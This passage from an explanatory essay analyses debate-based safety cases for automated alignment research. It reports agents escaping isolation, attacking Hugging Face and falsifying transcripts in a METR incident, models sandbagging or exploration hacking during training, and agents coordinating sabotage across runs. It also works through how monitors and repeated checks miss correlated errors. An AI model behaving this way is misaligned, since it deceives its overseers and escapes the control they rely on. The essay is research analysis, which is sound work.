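Now suppose that the agent makes no errors in 99% of runs and gets every action wrong in the other 1%, perhaps because the question in those runs involves a misconception that the judge shares. The average is still two bad actions per run, but the chance of sabotage is now 1 in 100, about 250 times higher. A data centre that completes two 12-hour runs a day would do 730 in a year. About seven of those would go badly wrong if errors cluster by run, compared with a 3% chance of any going badly wrong if errors are independent.

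An agent that could choose when to make errors would be even worse. With an average of two bad actions per run, it could make 10 in every fifth run and none in the others. It could then sabotage 20% of its papers without raising its average error rate above 1%, and no other pattern of errors would let it sabotage more. If the company knew only the average, it would need an error rate below 1 in 20,000 actions to be sure that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 was sabotaged.

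UK AISI's 2025 research agenda raises the same problem. Learning theory usually treats a model's remaining failures as random, while the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls where they occur. Buhl and colleagues would put a probability distribution over the error rate, which could account for possible bad runs. But the developer would have to know that distribution, and the regret bound gives only an average.

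Testing could help if the company looks for clusters of errors. Checking one action from each of 1,000 runs would find about 10 errors in either of the first two cases, so the company could not tell the cases apart. It could do so by checking a second action from each run where the first was bad. The second action would be bad 1% of the time if errors are independent, and always bad if whole runs go wrong. However, the person checking still has to recognise a bad action, and a misconception behind a bad run could mislead them too.

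The same issue affects the final check on the paper. Suppose a single debate misses 20% of sabotaged papers. If five debates miss independently, only 0.03% of sabotaged papers pass all five. If all five miss the same papers, 20% pass, and the four extra debates don't help. The truth is probably somewhere in between. For example, the debates might always miss a tenth of sabotaged papers and miss each of the rest independently with 11% probability. Each debate would still miss 20% overall, but about 10% of sabotaged papers would get through whether there were five debates or 50.

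Repeated debates are likely to miss the same errors, since they all use the same checker model and the same kind of judge. Extra debates also lead the company to reject more good research. If each debate independently rejects a sound paper 10% of the time, at least one of five debates will reject 41% of sound papers. Changing the judge, the debaters' model or the question under debate should help more than repeating the same debate.

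### How the argument could fail

Buhl and colleagues list several things that would undermine the claim that the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. One is that online training makes the agent more capable as well as more honest. It might learn to sabotage a paper with fewer bad actions. If it needed five instead of 10, the chance of sabotage with independent errors would rise from 0.004% to about 5%. If sabotage still took 10 bad actions but the error rate rose from 1% to 2%, the chance would be about 0.7%. The company would therefore have to redo its analysis as the agent improved.

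A paper might also mislead with true statements, which a debate about whether its claims are true would not reveal. Debating the agent's actions while it does the research should catch some of this, but Buhl and colleagues accept that small choices, each innocent on its own, could still add up to harm over many papers.

*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes a possible case in which every answer is reasonable, but the model consistently steers researchers away from a promising line of work or leaves openings in the company's code that it could exploit later. In the unlearning case, the agent might often have to choose between two methods that work equally well, and always recommend the one that is easier to reverse. Debate would uphold each recommendation because each is defensible. If the agent were choosing at random, it would pick the more reversible method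 twenty times in a row only about once in a million, so the pattern would be obvious to somebody who counted these choices, but it is hard to know what to count.

Pfau proposes making the model choose unpredictably among equally good answers, so that it cannot use the choice for some other purpose. Training a model to spread its choices evenly over all good answers is impractical because ordinary language and code allow far too many. He hopes instead to find a game between models whose best strategy produces choices that look random to a limited set of tests. Buhl and colleagues were working on the same idea under the name "unexploitable search". This approach could stop small biases from accumulating in one direction, though it would not make any single paper more accurate.

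The company must also follow its own procedure, which Buhl and colleagues suggest having outsiders verify. They also note that the agent might try to disable its online training. A commenter on the forum version thought it likely that the debaters, the simulated judge, or all of them together would persuade someone to let them out. One of the authors agreed that the claim about harm was "the weakest part" of the sketch, and said the sketch should have emphasized more the chance that the set-up would not hold. The authors had spent less time on it because they ultimately wanted an argument for more dangerous settings. This author was still more hopeful than the commenter that containment and monitoring could deal with such attempts for a while, and that debate could catch subtler sabotage during that time.

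### Whether the runs stay separate

The calculation of sabotage risk treats each run separately. At two bad actions per run, five cooperating runs would be enough to accumulate 10 bad actions, which would take less than three days at two runs a day. Buhl and colleagues have the company reset the data centre to prevent this, but they recognise that an agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of one model might not even need to exchange messages, since they could all introduce matching flaws if each expects the others to reason as it does.

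Isolation can fail in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared service for installing software, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

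The incident shows that ordinary infrastructure can become a channel its operators did not intend, but not that the sketch's isolation would fail, because these agents ran side by side, while the sketch has runs follow one another with a reset in between. The weight changes from online training also have to survive a reset, as do any findings that researchers use to write the next question. A company would need evidence that agents cannot use either to pass a plan to later runs.

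METR also found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Online training rewards an agent for its own results and relies on those rewards to discourage bad actions. If agents accept a loss in one run to help another, the rewards deter them less than the sketch requires. Their errors are also no longer independent, because an agent that finds a trick can share it with hundreds of others.

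Some agents also learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small instances of this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Debate over an agent's actions would be little use if the record were false, because the debaters would be arguing about something the agent had not done.

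According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxing, which means closing off the environment in which a model runs. It has cut its training clusters off from the internet, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they should have no access to. Such tests could provide some of the evidence needed to support the isolation claim. They would have to continue as models improve, because a barrier that stops this year's agents may not stop the next ones.

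### Settings where a single error matters

Buhl and colleagues do not expect the low-stakes claim to hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. The claim is doubtful even for the research agent, because Bowkis and colleagues fear the harm that a single overoptimistic safety assessment could do. When one error can be disastrous, retraining afterwards comes too late, so the developer has to know in advance how the model will behave on new inputs.

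Buhl and colleagues have two ideas for such settings. First, the model could propose many possible actions, and the company could hold the debates and retrain the model before carrying any of them out. The company could then correct errors in the proposals, but the chosen action could still contain a flaw that debate misses. Second, they hope the evidence gathered for the low-stakes case would support a stronger conclusion. For example, the company could use tools that find situations in which the model would behave badly, and train it on those situations before deployment. They also think a proven limit on errors should make people considerably more confident that the model is not badly misaligned, since judges may be least likely to miss the most serious errors. That is plausible for crude sabotage, but less so for a model that looks for serious errors the judge will miss.

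UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer determines the result. As with repeated debates, averaging helps only against errors that the outputs do not share.

Buhl and colleagues judge their own argument "not strong with current techniques". They hope to combine it with other evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internals, so that a flaw in one argument need not be fatal. In UK AISI's forum version, they add that they are not confident the remaining holes can be filled.

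OpenAI has begun to use safety cases in developing its own models. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company's guidelines for reinforcement learning have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Buhl and colleagues' sketch relies mainly on a guarantee about what training produces, and uses the offline data centre to limit the damage from remaining errors. OpenAI depends most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

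## Checking that a model has not held back strategies in training

Debate penalizes a false claim only when Bob raises an objection that the judge accepts. A lie that would lose at equilibrium can therefore keep winning until Bob makes such an objection. This is why the safety case sketch, like every other argument that debate rewards honesty, needs evidence that training has come close to an equilibrium.

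Suppose Bob checks the arithmetic in unlearning reports, reads the logs and catches careless grading, but never objects that a model might still have the knowledge and be withholding it. Alice can then claim that an ability is gone whenever the rest of her evidence is in order, and she will usually win whether or not the claim is true. Both debaters improve at everything else until their scores level off, and nobody can tell from the scores that an objection is missing.

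*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives a mathematical example of the same failure. Alice chooses one of two answers to a question and one of two arguments. The first argument proves the right answer whatever Bob says, while the second leads the judge to adopt Bob's reply. Alice keeps any combination that wins, and Bob always repeats her answer. One time in four, she starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. Bob agrees with her, so she wins and keeps giving the wrong answer forever. If Bob always contradicted her instead, she would make at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

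The paper also proves that, if the judge is faultless, the number of wrong answers Alice gives is at most the number of debates she loses plus the number Bob loses but could have won. For example, if Alice loses 300 of 10,000 debates and Bob could have won 200 of the other 9,700, at most 500 of her answers are wrong. A developer can count the 300, but counting the 200 requires knowing which winning objections Bob never raised. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that Bob missed few winnable debates.

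### Why training may stop short

A debater may fail to raise an objection because the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, never found it. The debaters may have settled on strategies that no small change improves, although a large change would. The other possible reason is exploration hacking, in which the model avoids a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes how a model could do this by giving certain high-scoring actions such a low probability that training never samples them.

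Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. If Bob raises the missing objection in one relevant debate out of 10,000, a run with 100,000 such debates will contain about ten examples to reinforce. If he raises it in one out of ten million, there is a 99% chance that a run of that size contains none. The transcripts would look the same whether Bob had never thought of the objection or was avoiding it. More training might help in the first case, but a model that is holding back could continue to do so.

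Buhl and colleagues also mention gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training by using its knowledge of how training changes its weights. They assume the system in their sketch is not capable enough to do this.

The theorem for prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates the probabilities of Alice's subclaims, allows training to stop short of equilibrium, but only by a tiny margin. With five levels, a growth factor of 4 and an error level of 0.05, the margin is 0.05/4⁶, or about 0.000012, in a game where the last payment can be as large as 1. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring the average reward that precisely would take about 1.7 billion debates. Real debaters might become honest well before training gets that close to equilibrium, but the proof would not cover them.

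Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded. But a high payoff does not prove success, because the theorem limits a dishonest Alice's payoff only if Bob plays well. If Bob never raises the decisive objection, she could earn a high payoff with false claims.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether language models would learn to play prover-estimator debate. They used separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, as Alice and Bob. Each debate was about whether a given answer to a multiple-choice question on a long passage was correct. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final subclaims.

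Training lasted up to 100 iterations. Bob learned in every iteration by adjusting his probabilities towards the judge's verdicts. Alice learned from her rewards in every fifth iteration, so she updated at most 20 times.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60% with no upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Larger Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, did not clearly improve either, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. In one debate by the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

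Guan and Hou conclude that training will not necessarily find an equilibrium that rewards honesty. Their results support this, but not the abstract's stronger claim that the agents converged on strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses. Alice barely changed, so the experiment shows a failure to learn rather than learned dishonesty. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say that the experiment does not refute the protocol. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, yet they also list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes.

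Bob's poor performance is still discouraging, because he had more help than the protocol would give him. He learned directly from verdicts on individual subclaims, while in the real game he would learn only from his wins and losses.

Training on simpler forms of debate has gone better. In the Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues ran matches between earlier and later versions of the debaters. The results suggest that Bob stopped improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. This is decent evidence that learning had levelled off, but not that the debaters had reached an equilibrium. All the opponents came from the same training run, so if one missed an objection, the others probably missed it too.

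### Evidence that models can hold back

Exploration hacking was hypothetical until researchers built models that do it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform on chosen tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the ability. Some models kept underperforming on those tasks while still learning others. On one set of tasks, a model that was only prompted to hold back recovered fully within 100 training steps, but a model trained to hold back kept doing so for more than 500. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training overrode an instruction to give wrong answers, but it may not as easily override behavior that was trained into a model.

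AI monitors could distinguish models that were holding back from models that were merely weak, even when the monitors saw only the outputs, without the reasoning. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, quickly restored the abilities the models had held back. In one test, ten training steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. But these models had at most 14 billion parameters and openly reasoned about underperforming. Jang and colleagues expect that larger models could hold back more subtly. Good examples may also be hard to get for fuzzy research tasks.

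Frontier models rarely held back to influence their training (exploration hacking) when their instructions said only that they were in training. Most answered honestly or refused to share dangerous knowledge. Jang and colleagues then had 12 models discover information about their training in files, in a scenario designed to give them a motive to underperform. An AI judge classified 17.9% of the responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% when they contained the most. Many models reasoned about their training without acting on it, so current models seem to lack mainly the inclination to hold back.

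It is unclear how hard it would be to stop a model from holding back strategies in training. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* predicts that training will easily remove this behaviour in some domains but is unlikely to in others. It also argues that developers can substantially lower the overall risk by applying countermeasures carefully.

### What debate needs and what it can supply

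Debate needs an exploration guarantee because its incentives depend on both debaters using their best strategies. It may also supply part of that guarantee, because Bob earns reward for finding what Alice left out. For example, if Alice does not mention that the attempts to restore the ability used only general textbooks, Bob has a reason to look for the omission, which a judge working alone might not notice. But using Bob's incentive to attack as proof that he is not holding back would be circular, because that incentive depends on Bob using his best strategies.

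Debate can help check only for omissions that might make Alice lose. If the debate is only about whether her report is true, for example, she can keep her best idea for a follow-up experiment to herself without hurting her chances of winning. Bob must also be able and willing to point out the omission, and checking whether he is requires something outside the ordinary game.

### Freezing one debater

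One proposal from Buhl and colleagues is to stop training Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward does not fall significantly, they would count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

A fall in Alice's win rate would show that Bob could have been doing better, so the two debaters were not at equilibrium. If her win rate dropped from 70% to 50%, Bob could have been winning at least 20 percentage points more often. The developer could read the new debates to see which objections he had started to use. But the drop would not show why he had not used them before. It also would not prove that Alice had been holding back, since she might already have been playing as well as anyone could against a strong Bob.

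The result can also mislead if Alice's reward doesn't fall. If Alice deliberately lost every debate, she would pass the test because her reward could not go any lower. The developer should therefore also freeze Bob and train Alice. If neither debater gains from extra training, they are at an equilibrium as far as the developer can tell from that training.

But the extra training may have the same blind spots as the original, especially if Alice and Bob began as copies of one model. If that model has a one-in-ten-million chance of raising the withholding objection in a given relevant debate, another 100,000 such debates will almost certainly not contain it. The test would be more convincing if Bob were built from an unrelated model. People could also write examples of objections they suspect are missing and train Bob to imitate them first, much as Jang and colleagues restored abilities with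 good examples, although this would only cover objections people had thought of.

No trial of the proposed test seems to have been published. Kenton and colleagues came closest with the test in which Bob learned to label Alice's solutions correctly, because those solutions were frozen. The result shows he had an ability that debate had not brought out. But the training rewarded him for correct labels rather than for winning, so the result does not show that he had been passing up wins in the original game.

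### Other proposed checks

The sketch lists several other ways to look for missing strategies. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a robust guarantee will need new methods for examining a model's internals.

| Proposal | What success would establish | Tried by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model to predict the reward from further exploration | Few high-reward options remain | No known trial |
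| Take the best of *n* attempts by a trusted model | A minimum that the trained model should reach | Only a related experiment, by Arcadia Alignment |
| Explain formally, from the model's internals, why training levelled off | Whether the likelier cause is equilibrium or poor exploration | No known trial |
| Use structure in the weights to find training data that would change the reward unusually strongly | Whether there are signs of exploration hacking | No known trial, though Jang and colleagues tested a simpler method |
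| Study model organisms, which are models built to show the behaviour | Whether countermeasures work and exploration hacking is unlikely | Yes, by Jang and colleagues, but not in debate |

The best-of-*n* method is the easiest to apply. If a trusted model finds a winning objection in 5% of independent attempts, 50 attempts will include at least one 92% of the time. A trained Bob who finds one in only 60% of comparable debates is falling short. But even if he matches the 92%, he might still be withholding objections that the trusted model could not produce. Arcadia Alignment's experiment used best-of-*n* selection to imitate debate training, not to check whether a trained model was holding back.

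A model that predicts the value of exploration has a similar weakness. It would have to learn from strategies that somebody had already tried, and its predictions might be least reliable for strategies unlike those.

Jang and colleagues used a simpler check, adding random noise to the model's weights. Moderate noise temporarily improved the performance of a model that was holding back, apparently by disrupting the habit, while ordinary performance only got worse. Buhl and colleagues propose a more ambitious check that would also identify the kind of data the model had avoided learning from.

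### Why the sketch does not try to define scheming

Buhl and colleagues prefer looking for missed reward to testing directly for scheming, which they consider too fuzzy to define. An exploration guarantee concerns only how well the model performs against a known objective. The developer need only show that Bob could have won more often by raising the withholding objection, without working out what he wants or why he never raised it.

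This standard misses strategies that a model can avoid without losing reward. Suppose two objections would win equally often, and Bob always chooses the one that reveals less about models like himself. He would pass because he gives up no reward, but Jang and colleagues still count this as exploration hacking if he does it to influence what training reinforces. The theorem for prover-estimator debate offers some protection because it limits wrong answers at every approximate equilibrium, including one reached this way, but it does not limit what else the model may be avoiding.

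An exploration guarantee is also useful only if the reward is right. If the reward is wrong, a model that has found all the best strategies may have found all the best ways to fool the judge. In the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit, Bob explored and found that the judge favoured longer critiques, and he soon won almost every debate. A model that held back from exploiting this flaw in the judge would have given up reward and failed the test.

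*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that a judge's wrong verdicts can lead debaters to make more mistakes than the judge does. In one constructed problem, debaters who cooperate to learn the truth average fewer than nine mistakes, however long they train, if the judge is always right. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts on average, the debaters can be made to average at least 1.5*k* mistakes.

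For some harder problems, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* times *d*, where *k* is the number of wrong verdicts and *d* is the number of mistakes there would be with a perfect judge. If *d* is 20, then 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates could lead to on the order of 2,000 wrong answers. These are worst cases, but better exploration would not remove them, because the bound applies to every possible way of learning.

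## The case that these weaker guarantees are not enough

Suppose everything described so far worked, so that debates find the points that matter, debaters lose reward for false claims, few papers contain errors, and neither debater holds anything back. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer relying on the resulting research could still deploy a dangerous model. Three of them have worked on debate themselves. Geoffrey Irving led the 2018 proposal, and Marie Buhl and Jacob Pfau helped write the debate safety case sketch.

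### A dangerous release without sabotage

The argument assumes that none of the research agents is scheming. It has five steps:

1. Before deploying a new model, the developer needs an overall safety assessment that shows a low risk of scheming and is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the models it gives a 1% risk really are scheming.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving the model a chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers measure proxies instead, such as its answers on honesty tests, signals from its internals or the behaviour of weaker models.
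3. Somebody then has to judge what the proxies imply about the real model, and how strong all the evidence is together. Both are fuzzy tasks, on which people make systematic errors.
4. Agents that learn from people's judgements reproduce those errors, and reviewers who share them do not notice.
5. The assessment is convincing but wrong, and the developer deploys the model.

Here, everyone sincerely believes that the work succeeded, whereas a developer that finds no way to align a model at least knows that it has failed. In the unlearning case, the research agent and the judge may both assume that a model that cannot answer a question does not contain the answer. Bob could object, but he would probably lose because the judge finds the assumption obvious.

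Other sciences have recovered from mistakes like this. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. They could correct the error because they could keep testing it. Bowkis and colleagues note that correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, researchers might not discover the error until they deploy the AI system.

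### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

People also make systematic errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI agents' errors may be harder to find. Debate should help with some of these problems and could make others worse.

Training is one cause, because the errors that survive it tend to be those that reviewers miss. Debate counters this by rewarding Bob for pointing out what a reviewer would overlook. But training then selects for errors that the judge misses even after hearing Bob.

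Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways that a reviewer would never think to check. Bob may be good at finding such mistakes, because he is a similar model and may pick up the same clues.

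The volume of research is also a problem, because agents can write papers much faster than people can. This means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. Debate saves the judge time by narrowing each paper to a disputed point, but the number of possible connections between papers grows faster than the number of papers. Twenty papers form 190 pairs, and 500 form 124,750.

Some arguments may be impossible for people to follow, because they use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns the agent has learned from vast amounts of data. Debate was meant for such cases, but it works only if the argument breaks down into steps the judge can check.

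Finally, copies of one model share weights, training data and any biases in the reward signal used to train them, so their papers are more likely to contain the same errors. If Alice, Bob and a simulated judge also come from that model, the debate has the same weakness. This could get worse once agents design their own measures of alignment, because a flaw in a measure affects every later study that uses it.

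### Five studies that share one measure

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming. Five studies test for scheming, and all five find nothing. Each study misses a scheming model 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm.

As with repeated debates over one paper, five independent studies all miss a scheming model in only 0.2⁵ of cases, or 0.03%. By Bayes' rule, the remaining chance that the model is scheming is

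0.1 · 0.00032 / (0.1 · 0.00032 + 0.9),

which is about 1 in 28,000. But suppose that all five studies use the same measure, and that the measure fails on 20% of scheming models. All five then miss together in 20% of cases, and the remaining risk is 1 in 46. The last four studies added nothing. A developer that assumed independence would be right about every study and wrong about the risk by a factor of about 600.

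Usually nobody is sure which case applies. Assuming the studies are otherwise independent, the table shows how the result depends on the chance that they share the flaw.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that all five miss a scheming model | Remaining chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 1 in 28,000 |
| 1% | 0.23% | 1 in 3,900 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1 in 870 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 1 in 225 |
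| 100% | 20% | 1 in 46 |

If the developer accepts a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, it would release the model if the chance of a shared flaw were 1% and hold it back if the chance were 5%, but few people could tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

Connections between studies can also be hard to see. Suppose studies A and B each miss half of all scheming models, independently of each other, and study C misses exactly the models that A and B both miss or both catch. Any two of the studies look independent, but 25% of scheming models get past all three, instead of the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. These connections can also change suddenly. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a new model learns gradient hacking, and every paper that had ruled out gradient hacking fails at once.

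### Debating the studies and debating the assessment

Debating each of the five studies separately gives the developer five correct verdicts but does not reveal whether the studies fail together. In each debate, Alice correctly claims that the study was sound and misses about 20% of scheming models. If Bob objects that the measure sometimes fails, Alice can reply that the 20% already allows for this, and she deserves to win.

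In a debate about the whole assessment, Bob could point out that all five studies use the same measure, and the judge could confirm this in a few minutes by reading how each study was done. Informed opponents are fairly good at directing a judge to this kind of evidence, so the developer should hold such a debate.

Debate is less likely to help if the studies share an unstated assumption. Bob first has to think of the assumption, and he may not if he is a copy of the agents that made it. The judge then has to estimate the probability that it is false, and neither debater can point to a document that settles whether that probability is 1% or 5%. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make connections easier to see, but the developer would have to trust whoever chose the papers.

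No existing protocol satisfies Bowkis and colleagues on this point. Prover-estimator debate seems to come closest, because Bob's probabilities for combinations of subclaims can represent studies that fail together. But the rules do not force him to get those probabilities right. If he wrongly treats the five studies as independent, his probability for each one is still correct and his total agrees with his other numbers, so Alice gains nothing on average when the judge settles a single study. She could make the studies' independence a separate subclaim, but the judge would then have to answer another fuzzy question.

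Breaking an assessment into parts leaves other fuzzy questions, such as how far the results of an experiment on a specially built model apply to the real one. The method still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

Developers could instead train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But checking this requires evaluating the new tests, which people do badly. A developer could use debate for that check, but then a failure in debate could also undermine this approach.

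Another suggestion is to have an agent periodically condense the literature into a few new studies, and to score these by how well a second agent can use them to predict the original papers' conclusions. People could realistically read the new studies, and there would be fewer connections to consider. However, an assumption that misled the entire literature would help the second agent predict the papers' conclusions, so the scoring would tend to preserve that assumption.

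### Whether alignment research is low-stakes

Individual papers are mostly low-stakes, as the debate safety case requires, because later work can contradict a mistaken unlearning report before anyone relies on it. But Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that although one sabotaged paper may do little damage, many could gradually distort a field's conclusions, with potentially catastrophic results.

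A decision to deploy a model is different because it relies on many papers at once and because developers make few such decisions. Christiano's bound on total harm is of little use when there are so few decisions. Even if the developer can retrain after each of ten deployments, the bound is roughly √10, or 3.2, times the most harm that one decision can do, so three of the ten could go as badly as possible without exceeding it.

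The plan for automated alignment research also makes errors harder to undo, because each generation of agents helps to assess the next. Suppose each assessment has an independent 2% chance of letting a scheming model through. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18%. A scheming model that got through would help to assess its successors, making later assessments less trustworthy.

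A developer can reduce the stakes of a deployment by giving the model limited access at first and withdrawing that access if something goes wrong. This works for faults that appear in ordinary use. But a scheming model would have reason to behave well until it had more access, so a good record under restrictions would be weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

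Even a long series of deployments might not teach developers how to judge alignment research. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients is more informative than testing it in a petri dish, but if the drug fails, it may kill a patient.

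Developers who want more capable AI can often find tests that are fairly direct and safe. To train a system to make money, for example, they could reward it for gains in a simulated trading account, then in a real account, then in the value of a whole company. The financial and legal risks increase, but even an irresponsible company could probably learn something from the last test and try again. This makes only the training feedback safe, not the system itself.

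The direct test of research on aligning superintelligence is to build a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safe tests, such as whether the research looks good to human reviewers, may not measure whether it would prevent one.

This is a serious problem for debate as an evaluator because, unlike a competition mathematics problem, the question of whether a superhuman model is safe has no known answer to check against. A developer could not tell from the debates alone when the process had begun to reward false assurances.

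The note leaves open whether alignment has any tasks with feedback that is safe and direct enough. Its author thinks the answer depends partly on how continuous AI progress is. Lessons from one model may carry over to the next if the next is only slightly more capable, but they may not if capabilities jump. In that case, alignment research could fall behind even if the problem is solvable in principle.

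### When automated research still needs a human argument

A developer might hope to rely on experiments instead of judging AI-written arguments. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* refers to four levels of automation set out by Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. At the first level, people write the algorithm for making models safe and AI systems take over some of the tasks. This level includes current tools such as Anthropic's auditing agents, which design tests and investigate new models.

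At the second level, AI systems write the algorithm and people check it with experiments they design themselves. At the third level, people also check the AI systems' reasoning and any new kinds of experiment the systems invent. At the fourth level, people trust the systems' own assessments of when they are right.

People who judge methods by experiments they designed themselves still face the hardest arguments, because passing is good evidence only if there is a reason to trust the experiments. Suppose they test an AI-written training method using honeypots, which are situations built to bring out bad behaviour. Somebody has to argue that suitable honeypots exist whenever a model is unsafe, that the search would find them, and that the AI system has not simply learned to pass this kind of test.

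People would need the same arguments if they had written the training method themselves. In this sense, the second level reduces to the first. Automation could still make the research much faster, but people would have to provide the safety argument, ideally before starting the programme. If they can make that argument, they may also be able to apply it to a simpler method that leaves less to the AI.

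If debate is one of the tests, the developer likewise needs its own reasons for trusting it, and cannot get them from the agents that debate is supposed to check. Debate has more to offer once people have to follow AI-written reasoning, but that is also when the judge's weaknesses matter most. Even evidence of danger can mislead, because an AI system might search through paraphrases of a harmless request until one makes a mostly aligned model misbehave. The judge would then have to decide whether anything similar would happen in real use.

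### Yudkowsky and Irving

How much these problems matter depends partly on how difficult alignment is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, debated Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The debate covered scalable oversight, the family of methods for supervising AI on hard tasks that includes debate. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of superintelligent systems, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

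Joe Carlsmith points out in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people who could solve the alignment problem by themselves would have to be able to recognise a solution. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view cannot assume that people have this ability, and has less reason to trust the competence of a judge from the same institutions, with or without a debate.

Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, he does not think experiments have settled whether debate works. In a forum comment about debate, he wrote that experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to reveal the problem.

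### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith is more optimistic than the critics because he thinks people can evaluate some kinds of alignment research fairly well. The easiest kind has a single number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary empirical science requires more judgement, but people have a good record of evaluating it, thanks to experiments and mathematics. He calls research conceptual when neither can check it. People then have to rely on thinking and arguing, as in philosophy or speculation about the future, and their disagreements tend to persist.

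By this standard, much alignment research is ordinary science. For example, a claim that an unlearning method has removed an ability leads to predictions that other researchers can test. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner provided some evidence that AI agents can do this kind of research. Their agents looked for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On average, the agents took six hours of repeated improvement to overtake the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, though each researcher had at most eight hours and could not refine their idea in the same way.

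Carlsmith also sets a more modest goal than aligning superintelligence directly. He wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He doubts that a team of untrained people could evaluate a new paper on string theory, even if AI systems debated it for them, and physicists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. But experts should find it much easier to evaluate research at their own level. The resulting systems could run large numbers of experiments on debate, interpretability and other methods, which would help people evaluate the conceptual work.

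However, the safety assessment is partly conceptual, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. In the example of the five studies, each study is ordinary science and the error comes from combining them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could combine the evidence for the first expert-level system without much conceptual help from AI. That would be safer than leaving it to agents, but it would not remove biases that people share. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that seemingly crisp tasks contain many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript. Agents would make those judgements even if people wrote the final assessment.

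Carlsmith adds that companies have a strong financial incentive to solve evaluation problems, because they also want AI to devise business strategies and find treatments for cancer. He accepts that mistakes in those fields may matter less and that solutions may come too late. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more pessimistic, noting that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue and can recover from failures, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. If that makes capabilities research inherently easier to automate, no amount of work on automating alignment will remove the difference.

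### Three types of alignment work

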